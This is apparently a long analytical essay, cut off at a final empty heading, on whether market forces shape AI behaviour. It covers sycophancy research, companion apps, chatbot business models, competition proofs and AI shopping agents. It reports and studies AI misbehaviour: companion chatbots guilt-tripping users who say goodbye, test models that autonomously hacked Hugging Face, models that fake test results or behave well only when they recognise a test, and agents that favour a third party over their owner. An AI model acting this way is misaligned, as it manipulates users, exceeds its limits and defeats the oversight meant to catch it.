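If sycophancy came mainly from preference training, one could say that users were getting what they asked for. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. One of their three tests measured how often a model validated users, avoided direct advice or accepted a doubtful premise. It gave these scores, where a higher percentage means more sycophancy:

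| Model | After learning to predict text | After learning from example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% |

The big increase came before preference training. The other two tests measured whether a model echoed users' opinions and whether it abandoned a correct answer when users pushed back. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But learning from example answers made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer than they had been after the first stage, and the largest late increase, in how often OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions, came from a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

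Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that goes with sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. Preferred replies triggered it more than rejected ones, so preferences did lean towards flattery. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference comparisons, and the four datasets that triggered the pattern most in each model all consisted of example answers. This suggests that sycophancy comes more from developers' choice of data than from what customers want.

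Users' tastes may still have influenced the training indirectly, because many of the example answers were written by larger models that had gone through preference training. Small models may also differ from the ones most people use. OpenAI thinks users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. That is compatible with these results if models already tend to flatter before preference training and users' approval then strengthens the tendency.

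Even so, the study weakens the excuse that flattery is what people want. Developers could choose less flattering examples without asking users to change their tastes. But they may have little commercial reason to do so if users then rate the model lower.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some chatbots offer friendship or romance instead of help with work. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that, across three sets of conversations with them, users said goodbye before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A goodbye shows the app's operator that the user wants to stop, which the operator of a video feed can only guess.

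The researchers had a language model play the user in short chats with six companion apps. It said goodbye 200 times on each app and recorded the replies. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at a secret or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
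| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. This fits the idea that how a company earns money affects how its chatbot behaves, but one app is not much evidence. The figures also don't prove that anyone designed the messages. A model trained on many romance novels might produce pleas to stay without being instructed to.

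In an experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and were then free to leave. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Needier messages, such as one claiming that the chatbot existed only for the user, kept people for 42 seconds.

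People who kept writing after a manipulative message did so out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and many were just being polite. Of these people, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Their extra messages are therefore very weak evidence of what they preferred, even though a company that measures engagement would count them as success.

These tactics may eventually drive users away. In another of the experiments, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially if the chatbot sounded coercive or needy. Hinting at a secret annoyed people much less and kept them on the app longest. A company that learned from both engagement and cancellations might therefore stop its chatbot from begging users to stay but still let it hint at secrets.

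### Loneliness and dependence over weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest large trial, from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

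People who used ChatGPT longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and people whose lives were getting worse may have talked to it more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent less time with other people. Without a group that used no chatbot, we can't tell whether ChatGPT or the season caused these changes.

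The random assignment gives better evidence about design. At the same amount of use, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though these advantages faded with heavy use. But the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use is harmful, comparing people with equal use leaves out part of the voice's effect.

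The trial provides only limited evidence about people who choose to use AI companions. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants earned $100 for a task that took about five minutes a day, and most had never used a companion app.

A shorter trial, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), did include people who used no chatbot. People who talked to a companion every day for a week were significantly less lonely afterwards than the comparison group on four of the seven days. They had also underestimated how much it would help. If lonely people generally make this mistake, some of them use companions too little, which is the opposite of the smoker's problem. A week is too short to show whether the benefit lasts or whether the companion replaces friends.

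The evidence for severe cases is mainly people's own stories. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use. Some people couldn't stop role-playing, some had become attached to an artificial friend or lover, and others kept asking questions for hours. These users could all get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort. Many described relapses and conflicts with the rest of their lives, as people with other addictions do. The researchers looked for such stories, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Some critics doubt that addiction is the right word, because there is little evidence of serious harm to people's daily lives.

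Character.AI, one of the apps in these stories, told users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". A warning about lost chats would help someone who clicked by mistake, but this one also makes leaving harder for someone who has decided to quit.

### How chatbots earn money

Chatbot companies earn money from subscriptions, usage charges, advertising and in-app purchases, and each gives them a different reason to care how much people talk to the chatbot. Longer conversations leave room for more advertisements. A company that charges a flat monthly fee needs people to keep subscribing but pays for the computing behind every reply, so it may earn most from subscribers who rarely visit, as a gym does. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage charges and targets for keeping customers both reward more conversation, even when a person would be better off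 with less.

Character.AI tried most of these. It lets people talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that the app had 20 million monthly users in early 2024, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and in 2024 Google rehired its founders in a deal that Futurism puts at $2.7 billion.

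Few of these users paid. Character.AI's subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, according to bankruptcy documents reported by the news site 404 Media and cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). At $9.99 each, that is about 280,000 subscribers, or roughly one in 70 of the users the company had in early 2024. It added in-app advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

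Character.AI was one of the most popular products in the world by the time people spent on it, but a small business by the money they spent. Many of its users were teenagers with little money, and people may not pay for something they value highly if they can get it free. But the gap shows how much what consumers seem to want can depend on whether we measure time or spending.

### What ended Character.AI

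Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). Families had sued the company, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Under this pressure, the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). State lawsuits followed, starting with Kentucky's in January 2026.

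Character.ai's accounts suggest that it would have lost money even without the lawsuits. From January to August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month in total. Even if it had matched its highest monthly revenue every month, it would have lost more than $4 million a month before legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

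But plenty of AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep supporting them. Lawsuits of unknown size and the loss of its teenage users must have made Character.AI harder to support. Most plausibly, high costs left the company dependent on investors, and legal trouble helped drive them away.

Neither product ended because consumers rejected it as bad for them. The company described its users as numerous and engaged right up to the bankruptcy. It failed because each conversation cost more than it earned, and that would have been true even if every conversation had been good for users. An equally harmful app with lower computing costs could have stayed in business until a court stopped it.

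The product may still outlast the company. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company said it hoped to sell the platform to someone who would keep it running, and that it would otherwise wind the platform down. Any buyer would also have to pay for every reply, so it would need to make replies cheaper or earn more from the people who stay.

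## Whether competition between AI providers protects users

Few of Character.AI's users paid, so they had little influence over the company. Customers should have more influence in a market where several strong AI companies compete for their money. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that in such a market, consumer preferences and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than their developers' own values will.

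Barnett argues that companies that ignore their customers usually lose out to companies that don't, and that the law limits what any of them can do. Both pressures already affected products such as GPT-4, and he expects them to continue. He doubts that there will be a "first" general AI in any meaningful sense, though many people imagine that markets will govern limited AI products only until one team builds it, and that its values will then depend almost entirely on that team's intentions. If AI becomes more capable gradually, outcomes will depend less on the character of someone like Sam Altman and more on the laws and structure of the market.

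The argument assumes that developers know how to make an AI system pursue the goals they choose. If they don't, customers could demand an honest assistant that no company knows how to build. The argument also assumes that ordinary people will still have money to spend. Barnett concedes that training advanced AI favours very large firms, which makes it hard for a competitor to unseat a leader, and that a government might take over AI development entirely. Because his argument includes regulation as well as customer demand, he could be right even if customers alone would achieve little.

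### How opposite biases can cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove mathematically in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can sometimes do nearly as well with several competing, biased AI models as with one that fully shares her interests.

One of their examples is a doctor who asks AI models which drug to prescribe. Each model comes from a drug company that wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, A and B. Half of the doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug cures 80% of patients and the wrong one cures 60%. The doctor and both companies count each percentage point as one point, and a company gets 30 extra points when she prescribes its drug. For a patient who needs drug B, the scores are:

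| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 60 | 80 |
| Company A | 90 | 80 |
| Company B | 60 | 110 |
| Average of the two companies | 75 | 95 |

Company A would rather the doctor prescribed the wrong drug. But on average, the companies favour drug B by 20 points, the same margin as the doctor, because their biases add 15 points to each drug.

The doctor can benefit from this average without anyone calculating it. Suppose she uses company A's model, which always recommends drug A. On average 70% of her patients recover, so company B gets 70 points per patient. If company B releases an honest model, she switches to it. Recovery rises to 80% and half of her patients now get drug B, so company B gets 80 + 15 = 95 points. Company A also gets 95, down from 100, but it can't win her back with worse advice. Company B might do even better with a model only slightly less biased than company A's,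 but company A could then offer a less biased one. As long as the doctor is getting less than the best advice, at least one company would gain by offering her the best advice.

In general, let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to U_k be the values to the k companies. The condition is that for every action and every set of facts,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

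The weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error. In the doctor's case both weights are ½, c is −15 and ε is 0.

The proof assumes an equilibrium, in which no company can gain by changing its model alone. Each company therefore values the current outcome at least as highly as the one it could bring about by offering the best possible advice, so the weighted average of the companies' values is also at least as high for the current outcome. This average is always within ε of the user's own value, so she can lose at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned model.

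Collina and colleagues prove versions of this for three kinds of user:

- A user who consults all the models and makes perfect use of their answers loses at most 2ε, provided that a perfectly aligned model could have shown her the best action.
- A user who honestly reports her beliefs to every model, and usually but not always picks the option that looks best, loses somewhat more. Her imperfect choices among n options cost her up to ln(n)/λ, where λ measures how reliably she picks the better one. With ten options and a λ of 50, that is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Her knowledge and the models' must also overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful.
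- A user who tests all the models and then uses only the best one, like the doctor, loses at most 2ε without any further condition. An employer who signs a contract with one AI company after a trial is in a similar position.

### Whether real errors cancel

Collina and colleagues also tested how easily a weighted average can match a user's values. In one experiment, a language model stood in for a human judging 1,000 moral scenarios, and 100 versions of the same model with reworded instructions stood in for imperfect AI products. The best weighted average of the 100 had about 52% less error than the best single version. When the target was real people's average film ratings, it had about 71% less. The simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so the weights matter. In simulated markets with up to six companies, users generally did better as more companies joined, and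 often gained most when the second joined.

These experiments show that errors can cancel, but a hundred rewordings of one instruction aren't a hundred companies. The paper also gives a number of models that is sure to be enough if each aims at the user's interests and misses at random, independently of the others. With m possible actions, n possible sets of facts and a chance δ that the condition fails, it is enough that

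k > ln(2mn/δ) / (2ε²)

With ten actions, ten sets of facts, a δ of 5% and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 415 models. Fewer might be enough, since the formula covers the worst case and gives every model the same weight. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and their models probably make many of the same errors because the companies use similar data and methods.

### Users who want different things

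The doctor's case has only one user, while *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers many users with different interests. If companies can offer each person her own version of a model, as chatbots with memory do, competition can protect each user. This protection still requires that the companies' goals for each user average out to roughly what she wants for herself.

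If each company has to offer the same model to everyone, competition can fail all users. Suppose two AI companies have invested in rival shops, and both shops want a forecast of next month's demand. Each company gains 1 point if its own shop gets an accurate forecast and 3 points if the rival shop gives up on forecasting. If each company could give its own shop a private model, it would help that shop, and both shops would get good forecasts. But a public model that helps one shop also helps the other. A company therefore gets 1 point for offering an accurate public model and 3 for offering a useless one, so both companies can settle on useless models.

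Collina and colleagues tested these conditions on American opinion surveys, treating groups such as liberals and conservatives as the users and language models as the companies. The condition for personalised models fitted better as they added models. Errors were 30% to 40% larger for the stricter condition, which protects users of a shared model.

Even with personalised models, the guarantee covers only information that all the relevant companies have. If only one company knows about a flaw in its model, no rival can win its customers by telling them about the flaw.

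### A bias that every company shares

The drug companies' biases cancel because they favour different drugs. Suppose instead that both AI companies earn money from pharmacies and gain 30 points from any prescription. The doctor now treats a mild illness from which 85% of patients recover with rest and 80% with either drug. Both companies score a drug at 110 and rest at 85, so any weighted average favours a drug by 25 points, although the doctor should favour rest by 5. If both models always recommend a drug, neither company gains by making its model honest. The doctor would choose the honest model, but that company's score would fall from 110 to 85.

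A shared interest in engagement could have the same effect. If every AI company gains when people spend an extra hour talking to AI, no weighting of the companies' interests will match the interests of a user who would rather go to bed. This is an inference from the model's assumptions, and it may be too pessimistic about real companies. In the model, a company cares only about what the user does, not about whose product she uses. A real company earns nothing from the hour she spends with a rival, so it has a reason to offer her something better if she would notice and switch.

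The proofs also assume that the user correctly identifies the best model for her, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is demanding. Suppose an honest opinion of her business plan is worth 10 points to her over the next few years but gives her only 6 points of satisfaction today, while a flattering opinion is worth 4 points in the long run and gives her 8 today. If she chooses by today's satisfaction, as people may do when they rate flattering models higher, a company that makes its model honest will lose her as a customer.

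The proof then fails, because it depends on better advice winning the user. Competition could still give people what satisfies them when they choose, and do so just as well. Personalisation might make the problem worse, since a company could learn what kind of flattery each user likes. These points are also inferences from the model, which does not predict how people choose an assistant.

### Qualities a buyer cannot test

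Even a careful buyer who cares only about long-term results can't judge everything she buys. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) points out that customers can't easily predict how often an AI product will make things up. Some companies take advantage of this. DoNotPay, for example, falsely claimed that its "robot lawyer" could replace human legal expertise. A hotel guest can at least find a hidden parking charge on her bill, but someone with a badly drafted contract may not discover the problem for years.

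Qian and colleagues model a company that provides a general AI model and two firms that adapt it for sale, for example as legal assistants. In their model, policies that strengthen competition over quality always benefit consumers, while policies that strengthen price competition do so only when computing or preparing data is expensive. Lower prices can hurt buyers by leaving firms with less reason to pay for improvements. Whether competition helps users therefore depends partly on what companies compete on, and they can compete on quality only if buyers can see it.

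Rare failures are especially hard to see. Suppose one assistant makes a disastrous mistake in one task out of 10,000, and its rival in one out of 100,000. A business that tries each on 500 tasks has about a 95% chance of seeing no disaster from the worse assistant, so the two will probably look equally safe. It would need to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the worse one fail even once. Customers together run far more tasks than that, so they could learn which assistant is safer if they published the failures they saw. But a business may not want to publicize its assistant's disasters.

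More testing would do little to expose a deceptive model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Some buyers also want dangerous capabilities. A model that is good at finding security holes in software helps a company repair its systems, but is just as useful to a thief.

### Harm to people who are not customers

The thief's victims aren't the ones buying the AI, so they can't withhold a purchase. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball on a hypothetical cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put the company's value at $800 billion, so its entire value would cover only 16% of the damage.

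Suppose the chance of such an attack is one in a thousand each year, and a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would prevent it. The safeguard would avoid $5 billion of expected damage a year but save the company at most $800 million, so a company that counted only its own losses wouldn't pay for it. Customers have little reason to pay for it either, because one purchase hardly changes the outcome. A company that slows down to be careful therefore risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

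AI can also harm outsiders before anyone buys it. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that two models it was testing had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

### Whether unsafe AI sells

Companies may still find that unsafe AI is bad for business. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Want to win the AGI race?*, asked whether a company could deploy a future model throughout the economy if it couldn't reliably stop the model from breaking the law. He thought the difficulty of aligning advanced AI could become the main obstacle to selling it. Even if there were only a 50% chance of this, a company that had solved the problem would own something extremely valuable.

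But much of the pressure Aschenbrenner describes comes from newspapers, employees, company boards and governments, not from buyers. He expected the public to react as it did to Covid, late and clumsily but with great force. *Why AI safety should be for profit* also argues that companies act because of lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep talented staff. It compares AI safety with cybersecurity, which grew into a large industry once break-ins became expensive.

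Buyers do directly influence some problems. In a forum discussion started by ceselder, one participant said alignment was probably the biggest obstacle to selling AI agents, because companies don't want their products to leak personal information or write code that fakes its test results. Another replied that some essential research, such as work on preventing a model from scheming, is unlikely to increase profits. A company would probably earn more by spending the same money to make its models cheaper, more capable or more engaging.

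Both participants could be right. A customer can discover a faked test result, but not a hidden aim, by running the software. If customers pay only for the absence of visible problems, the cheapest solution may be to train a model to stop showing them. A company could do this in good faith without knowing that the cause was still there.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies have had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since the Hugging Face incident, but warns that they might fix problems superficially, in ways that produce deceptive AI. According to the paper, visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks, so a superficial fix would leave the problem in place and remove a warning that might have led someone to solve it. Some commercial work should also help with hidden problems, because a tool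 that shows why an agent faked a test result might reveal other kinds of deception. How much it helps depends on whether the visible and hidden problems have similar causes, which customers cannot judge.

### Business customers and the cost of leaving

Businesses can put more pressure on AI companies than individuals can, because they can run trials, hire specialists and negotiate contracts. They also spent $177 billion on deploying AI, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026). Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the market looking large.

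Many businesses seem willing to change providers. The payments company Ramp tracks AI spending by more than 70,000 American companies that use its cards and bill-payment service. In May 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI among them by 41% to 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026) reports that OpenAI was catching up by August. Begeek writes that companies switch easily in response to performance, price and restrictions on data. Price may have helped OpenAI, since The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic's firm stance on discounts gave OpenAI an opportunity.

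This is good evidence that AI companies have to compete on price and performance. It is weaker evidence that customers punish bad conduct, because spending records don't show why a customer left. Some customers may pay extra for a company that treats outsiders well, as some shoppers did for fair trade coffee. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o were defending a product they liked, which is a different motive from protecting outsiders.

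Leaving is harder for a business that has built its own systems on a provider's tools. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes an August survey of businesses that use AI agents. Of the 75 that used OpenAI's tools for building agents, 52 called them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Some businesses used both, so they already had a second supplier if they wanted to leave one.

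The survey is small and doesn't measure the cost of switching, but an example shows why that cost matters. Suppose a business plans three years ahead and would have to spend $300,000 rewriting and retesting its systems to switch. It will do so only if a rival's product is worth at least $100,000 a year more to it. Its current supplier can therefore let its product become almost that much worse than the rival's without losing the customer.

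A business may also want an AI to behave differently from how the people using it would like. A phone company might prefer a customer-service assistant that talks callers out of refunds, and callers can't choose another assistant without changing phone companies. But when businesses and the public use the same underlying model, the public may benefit from what businesses demand. If a bank's complaints lead a developer to stop its model from faking test results, a student who uses the model to write software benefits too.

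Customers can also avoid depending on one provider by using *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded, so people who become attached to an open-weight model, as some did to GPT-4o, can keep it. A business can also move its copy to a different hosting company without changing models. Collina and colleagues count open-weight models among the shared models, for which competition gives a weaker guarantee, but a business with enough skill can retrain its copy to suit its needs. Retraining also lets criminals remove the safeguards that protect other people.

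## When AI agents do the buying, and when people have less to spend

Competition between AI companies protects a user only if she can tell which product serves her. She could leave that choice to an AI *agent*, a system that carries out tasks for its owner. Amazon and Meta already offer agents that buy things once the customer approves (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026, *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*). An agent that had an accurate picture of her interests could correct her mistakes as a buyer, but one that had the wrong picture, or served somebody else, would make new mistakes.

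### Advice for one person at a time

Automatic enrolment raises retirement savings, but it pushes everyone in the same direction. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, hope that AI can instead help each person work out what she wants. They write a person's mistake as

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Here D(X) is what she chooses in circumstances X, and D*(X) is what she would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They call D* her "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. D* is close to a considered preference.

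Suppose a worker saves 3% of her pay but would save 8% on reflection, so her error, ε, is −5 percentage points. Her colleague saves 6%, but he has expensive credit card debt and would save only 2% on reflection, so his ε is +4. A default that raises everyone's savings by five points would correct her error but increase his to +9. Someone who relies on revealed preference would assume both errors are near zero and leave both savings rates alone.

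A human adviser can tell the two apart. In an American savings programme called Save More Tomorrow, 286 of 315 employees accepted a meeting with a financial consultant. Of those, 28% raised their savings at once, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% made no change. The consultant's software usually recommended the largest increase the plan allowed, but he found that workers who heard this did nothing. He therefore suggested smaller increases to most employees.

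An AI adviser could offer such conversations to almost anyone, and could also read the small print. Ludwig and colleagues asked a language model to explain two credit card offers, and its summary highlighted late fees that were easy to miss in the originals, but they didn't test whether people who read the summary chose better cards. Firms can often get round a fixed disclosure rule, but a program that reads the whole contract is harder to evade. When American card companies had to state the monthly payment that would clear a balance in three years, customers' payments hardly changed, perhaps because the figure appeared on the statement and not where people paid.

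It is also hard to know when advice has brought someone closer to her considered preference. Ludwig and colleagues suggest showing a random sample of users other arguments and framings of the decision. If their choices don't change, they may have reached their considered preferences. But stubborn people would pass this test too. A gambler who is sure he breaks even might stick to his view however anyone frames the question.

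Nagaraj (2025) objects in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"* that a person can endorse a choice on reflection today and still think it wrong at seventy. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such cases by definition, since they judge a decision by what the person could have known when she made it. That seems right when a choice turns out badly through bad luck, but it is less convincing for a smoker who knew the risks at thirty, because her later regret is some evidence that she gave them too little weight.

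Nagaraj also warns that an AI adviser may flatter people, or sound so authoritative that they stop thinking. In a small simulation, he gave one AI agent a bias towards a luxury car that didn't suit its values. A personal prompt to reflect changed the agent's choice, but a general reminder about practicality didn't. But the program sent the personal prompt only after an agent chose the luxury car, so its designer already knew which choice was the mistake.

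### Instructions or past choices

An agent can learn its owner's preferences from her instructions or from her behaviour. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure sum or an 80% chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agents.

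The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. They predicted the new choices with the following accuracy:

| What the agent received | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Past choices did better than people's instructions, but only by three points. They were also easy to collect, since two well-chosen questions were enough to match those instructions. The AI-written instructions did almost as well as the choices, so the information can be put into words, but people left much of it out. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

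Instructions worked worst for people whose choices are hard to sum up in a rule. For example, someone may prefer a sure $10 to an 80% chance of $15, but prefer a 20% chance of $15 to a 25% chance of $10. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so standard theory predicts that this person would choose the $10 option again. Each reversal of this general kind lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with choices.

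People were poor judges of which agent suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance. This gives less reason to hope that buyers will reward whichever agent understands them best.

The experiment counts an agent as correct if it does what its owner would have done. This measure is sensible for most lotteries but would be a poor one for cigarettes. Suppose a smoker wants to quit. An agent given only her purchase history orders a pack every day and scores nearly 100%. An agent told that she wants to quit orders none and scores zero, although it may be doing what she would want on reflection. Ludwig and colleagues warn that algorithms that predict mistakes more accurately may amplify them. Ellis and Huang name present bias as a problem for future work because it makes a person's true preferences unclear.

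Developers may unintentionally influence whether an agent follows a user's instructions or her past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, an agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If this pattern extended to shopping, the smoker's choice of supplier would affect whether her agent followed her plan or her habit. An agent that held her to the plan would work as a commitment device only if she couldn't overrule it when she had a craving.

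### Testing whom an agent serves

An agent might also understand its owner perfectly and still favour someone else, such as a hotel chain that pays its developer a commission. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, shows how to detect this from the agent's choices. He separates two things. *Alignment*, in his narrower sense, is how closely the agent's own ranking of the options matches its owner's. *Compliance*, written α, is how often the agent follows the owner's ranking instead of its own. In his model,

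agent's chance of choosing an option = α × owner's chance + (1 − α) × chance under the agent's own ranking

Each ranking gives every option a score, and the chance of choosing an option is its score divided by the total for all the options available. Suppose a traveller's scores for hotels A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1. Her agent's own scores are 1, 2 and 3, and it follows hers half the time. An outside observer sees only these choices:

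| | A, with all three available | B, with all three available | A, with only A and B | B, with only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

The traveller favours A over B by three to two whether or not C is available. The agent chooses A and B equally often when C is available, but chooses B more often when it isn't. No single set of scores can produce that shift, so a second ranking must be at work. If P is the agent's chance, H is the traveller's, and the subscript is the number of hotels available, then

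α = [P₃(A)P₂(B) − P₃(B)P₂(A)] / [P₃(A)H₂(B) + H₃(A)P₂(B) − P₂(A)H₃(B) − H₂(A)P₃(B)]

This comes to (1/45) / (2/45) = 1/2, so the agent follows her preferences half the time. Subtracting her share of its choices leaves the agent's own ranking, which is the reverse of hers, with C first.

The distinction matters even when an agent seems to behave well. An agent that shares the traveller's tastes and one that has opposite tastes but always obeys her would book the same hotels, so the formula gives the same result for both. But if the second agent obeyed even slightly less often, the traveller could end up much worse off.

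Once a customer has handed over all her bookings to an AI agent, an observer may see only the agent's choices. Suleymanov proves that if there are at least four hotels, the observer can still generally recover both the customer's ranking and the agent's, but not tell which is whose. A regulator could therefore find a conflict of interest without asking the customer anything.

The method needs many repeated choices, and an agent that recognised the test could behave better during it. It also treats the owner's choices as the standard, so an agent that faithfully reordered the smoker's cigarettes would pass. Yamin, Tang and colleagues take a more practical approach in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model how likely various outcomes are and what it would decide, then estimate which outcomes its decisions tend to avoid. *Choice via AI* (2026) adds a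 simpler source of error, that an agent may misread what is on offer.

### How sellers respond

The savings from even a loyal agent may not last, because sellers can change their prices. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a hotel sells a $100 room for $85 because three-quarters of its guests later pay $20 for parking. Suppose agents help a third of those guests avoid the charge at no cost. Parking then brings in only $10 per guest, so the room price rises to $90. Guests with agents pay $90 instead of $105, but those who still pay for parking spend $110, so the agents have helped their owners partly at the expense of people without one.

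Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this prediction in a simulated car rental market in which language models played the renters, the assistants and six sellers. The contract had a daily rate and two fees. A renter could avoid one fee only by refuelling the car in person. The other was for an extra that she or an assistant could cancel online before a deadline. Half of the 200 renters received assistants, and a tenth of the population never had one. Huang and Xiao ran 30 such markets and compared each with a copy in which nobody received an assistant.

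When sellers couldn't change their terms, renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day. Once sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. About $5 of that came from lower bills. The rest came from avoiding taxis, which renters without assistants sometimes had to take because they failed to finish a booking. Sellers raised the daily rate by $4.40 and recovered a little over half of the fee revenue they had lost.

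Renters who never had an assistant paid 38 cents a day more, with a margin of error of 94 cents, so there may have been no effect on them. A simpler model, in which sellers followed fixed rules, had predicted they would pay $3.60 more. The language-model sellers often cut or dropped their fees, which helped everyone and roughly offset the higher rate. In another version, with a different language model and low fees from the start, renters without assistants paid $4.70 less. The harm to these renters therefore seems to depend on how much sellers rely on fees and how strongly they resist cutting them.

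Sellers can also obstruct the assistant. It cancelled the extra in time on 97% of rentals, but on just 13% when the seller accepted cancellations only by phone.

These results are weaker evidence about real customers. The simulated renters read the terms on more than 80% of days, whereas a study that tracked real shoppers found that at most 1% opened a software licence. So real people may gain more from an assistant, and sellers may have more fee revenue to protect. Huang and Xiao cite a field experiment in which a shopping tool that showed the full price removed most of the overcharge from hidden fees for its users, but the experiment couldn't show what sellers would do if everyone had the tool.

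An assistant can also harm shoppers by leaving the final choice to them. Guo and colleagues model shoppers who give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out in a comparison. Suppose a woman used to choose between a good blender, worth $100 to her and priced at $60, and a poor one. She bought the good one and came out $40 ahead. Her assistant now shows her the good blender, which has fallen to $58, next to a middling one worth $80 to her and priced at $45. The two are fairly close in quality, so the price difference stands out and she buys the middling one. She comes out only $35 ahead, even though the assistant ranked both correctly and her best option got cheaper.

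An agent that chose for her would have bought the good blender. But in the same model, handing over the choice can also raise prices. Makers of good products have to keep their prices low when buyers give too little weight to quality, and they can charge more when an agent values quality fully.

### Spending that depends on wages

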